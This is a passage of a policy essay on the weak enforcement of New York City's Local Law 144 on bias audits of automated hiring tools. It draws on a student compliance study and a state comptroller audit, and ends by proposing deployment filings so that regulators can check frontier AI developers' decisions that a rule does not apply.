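New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a legal audit requirement that the government does little to check. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have had an independent audit for race and sex bias within the previous year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

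For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Some of the other employers may not have used an automated tool, and others may have used one that the law doesn't cover, so these figures don't mean that about 95% of the employers broke the law.

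The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer is the first to decide whether its tool does. If a recruiter weighs a computer's score with several other factors, the employer might conclude that it needs neither an audit nor a notice. An employer can also notify candidates in ways other than posting on its website. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations without seeing how the employer makes its decisions, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

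The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases are only potential for the same reason as in the student study, but the department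 had clearly missed many that deserved a closer look.

Frontier AI should be easier to police in one respect, because there are far fewer companies to watch. But AI developers also decide for themselves whether a rule applies, as xAI did when it exempted a coding model from its limit on dishonesty. A state could reduce this problem by requiring each developer to file a list of its deployments, with a dated reason for every release condition it decided did not apply. A missing entry would be evidence of a breach, and an auditor could test the reasons.
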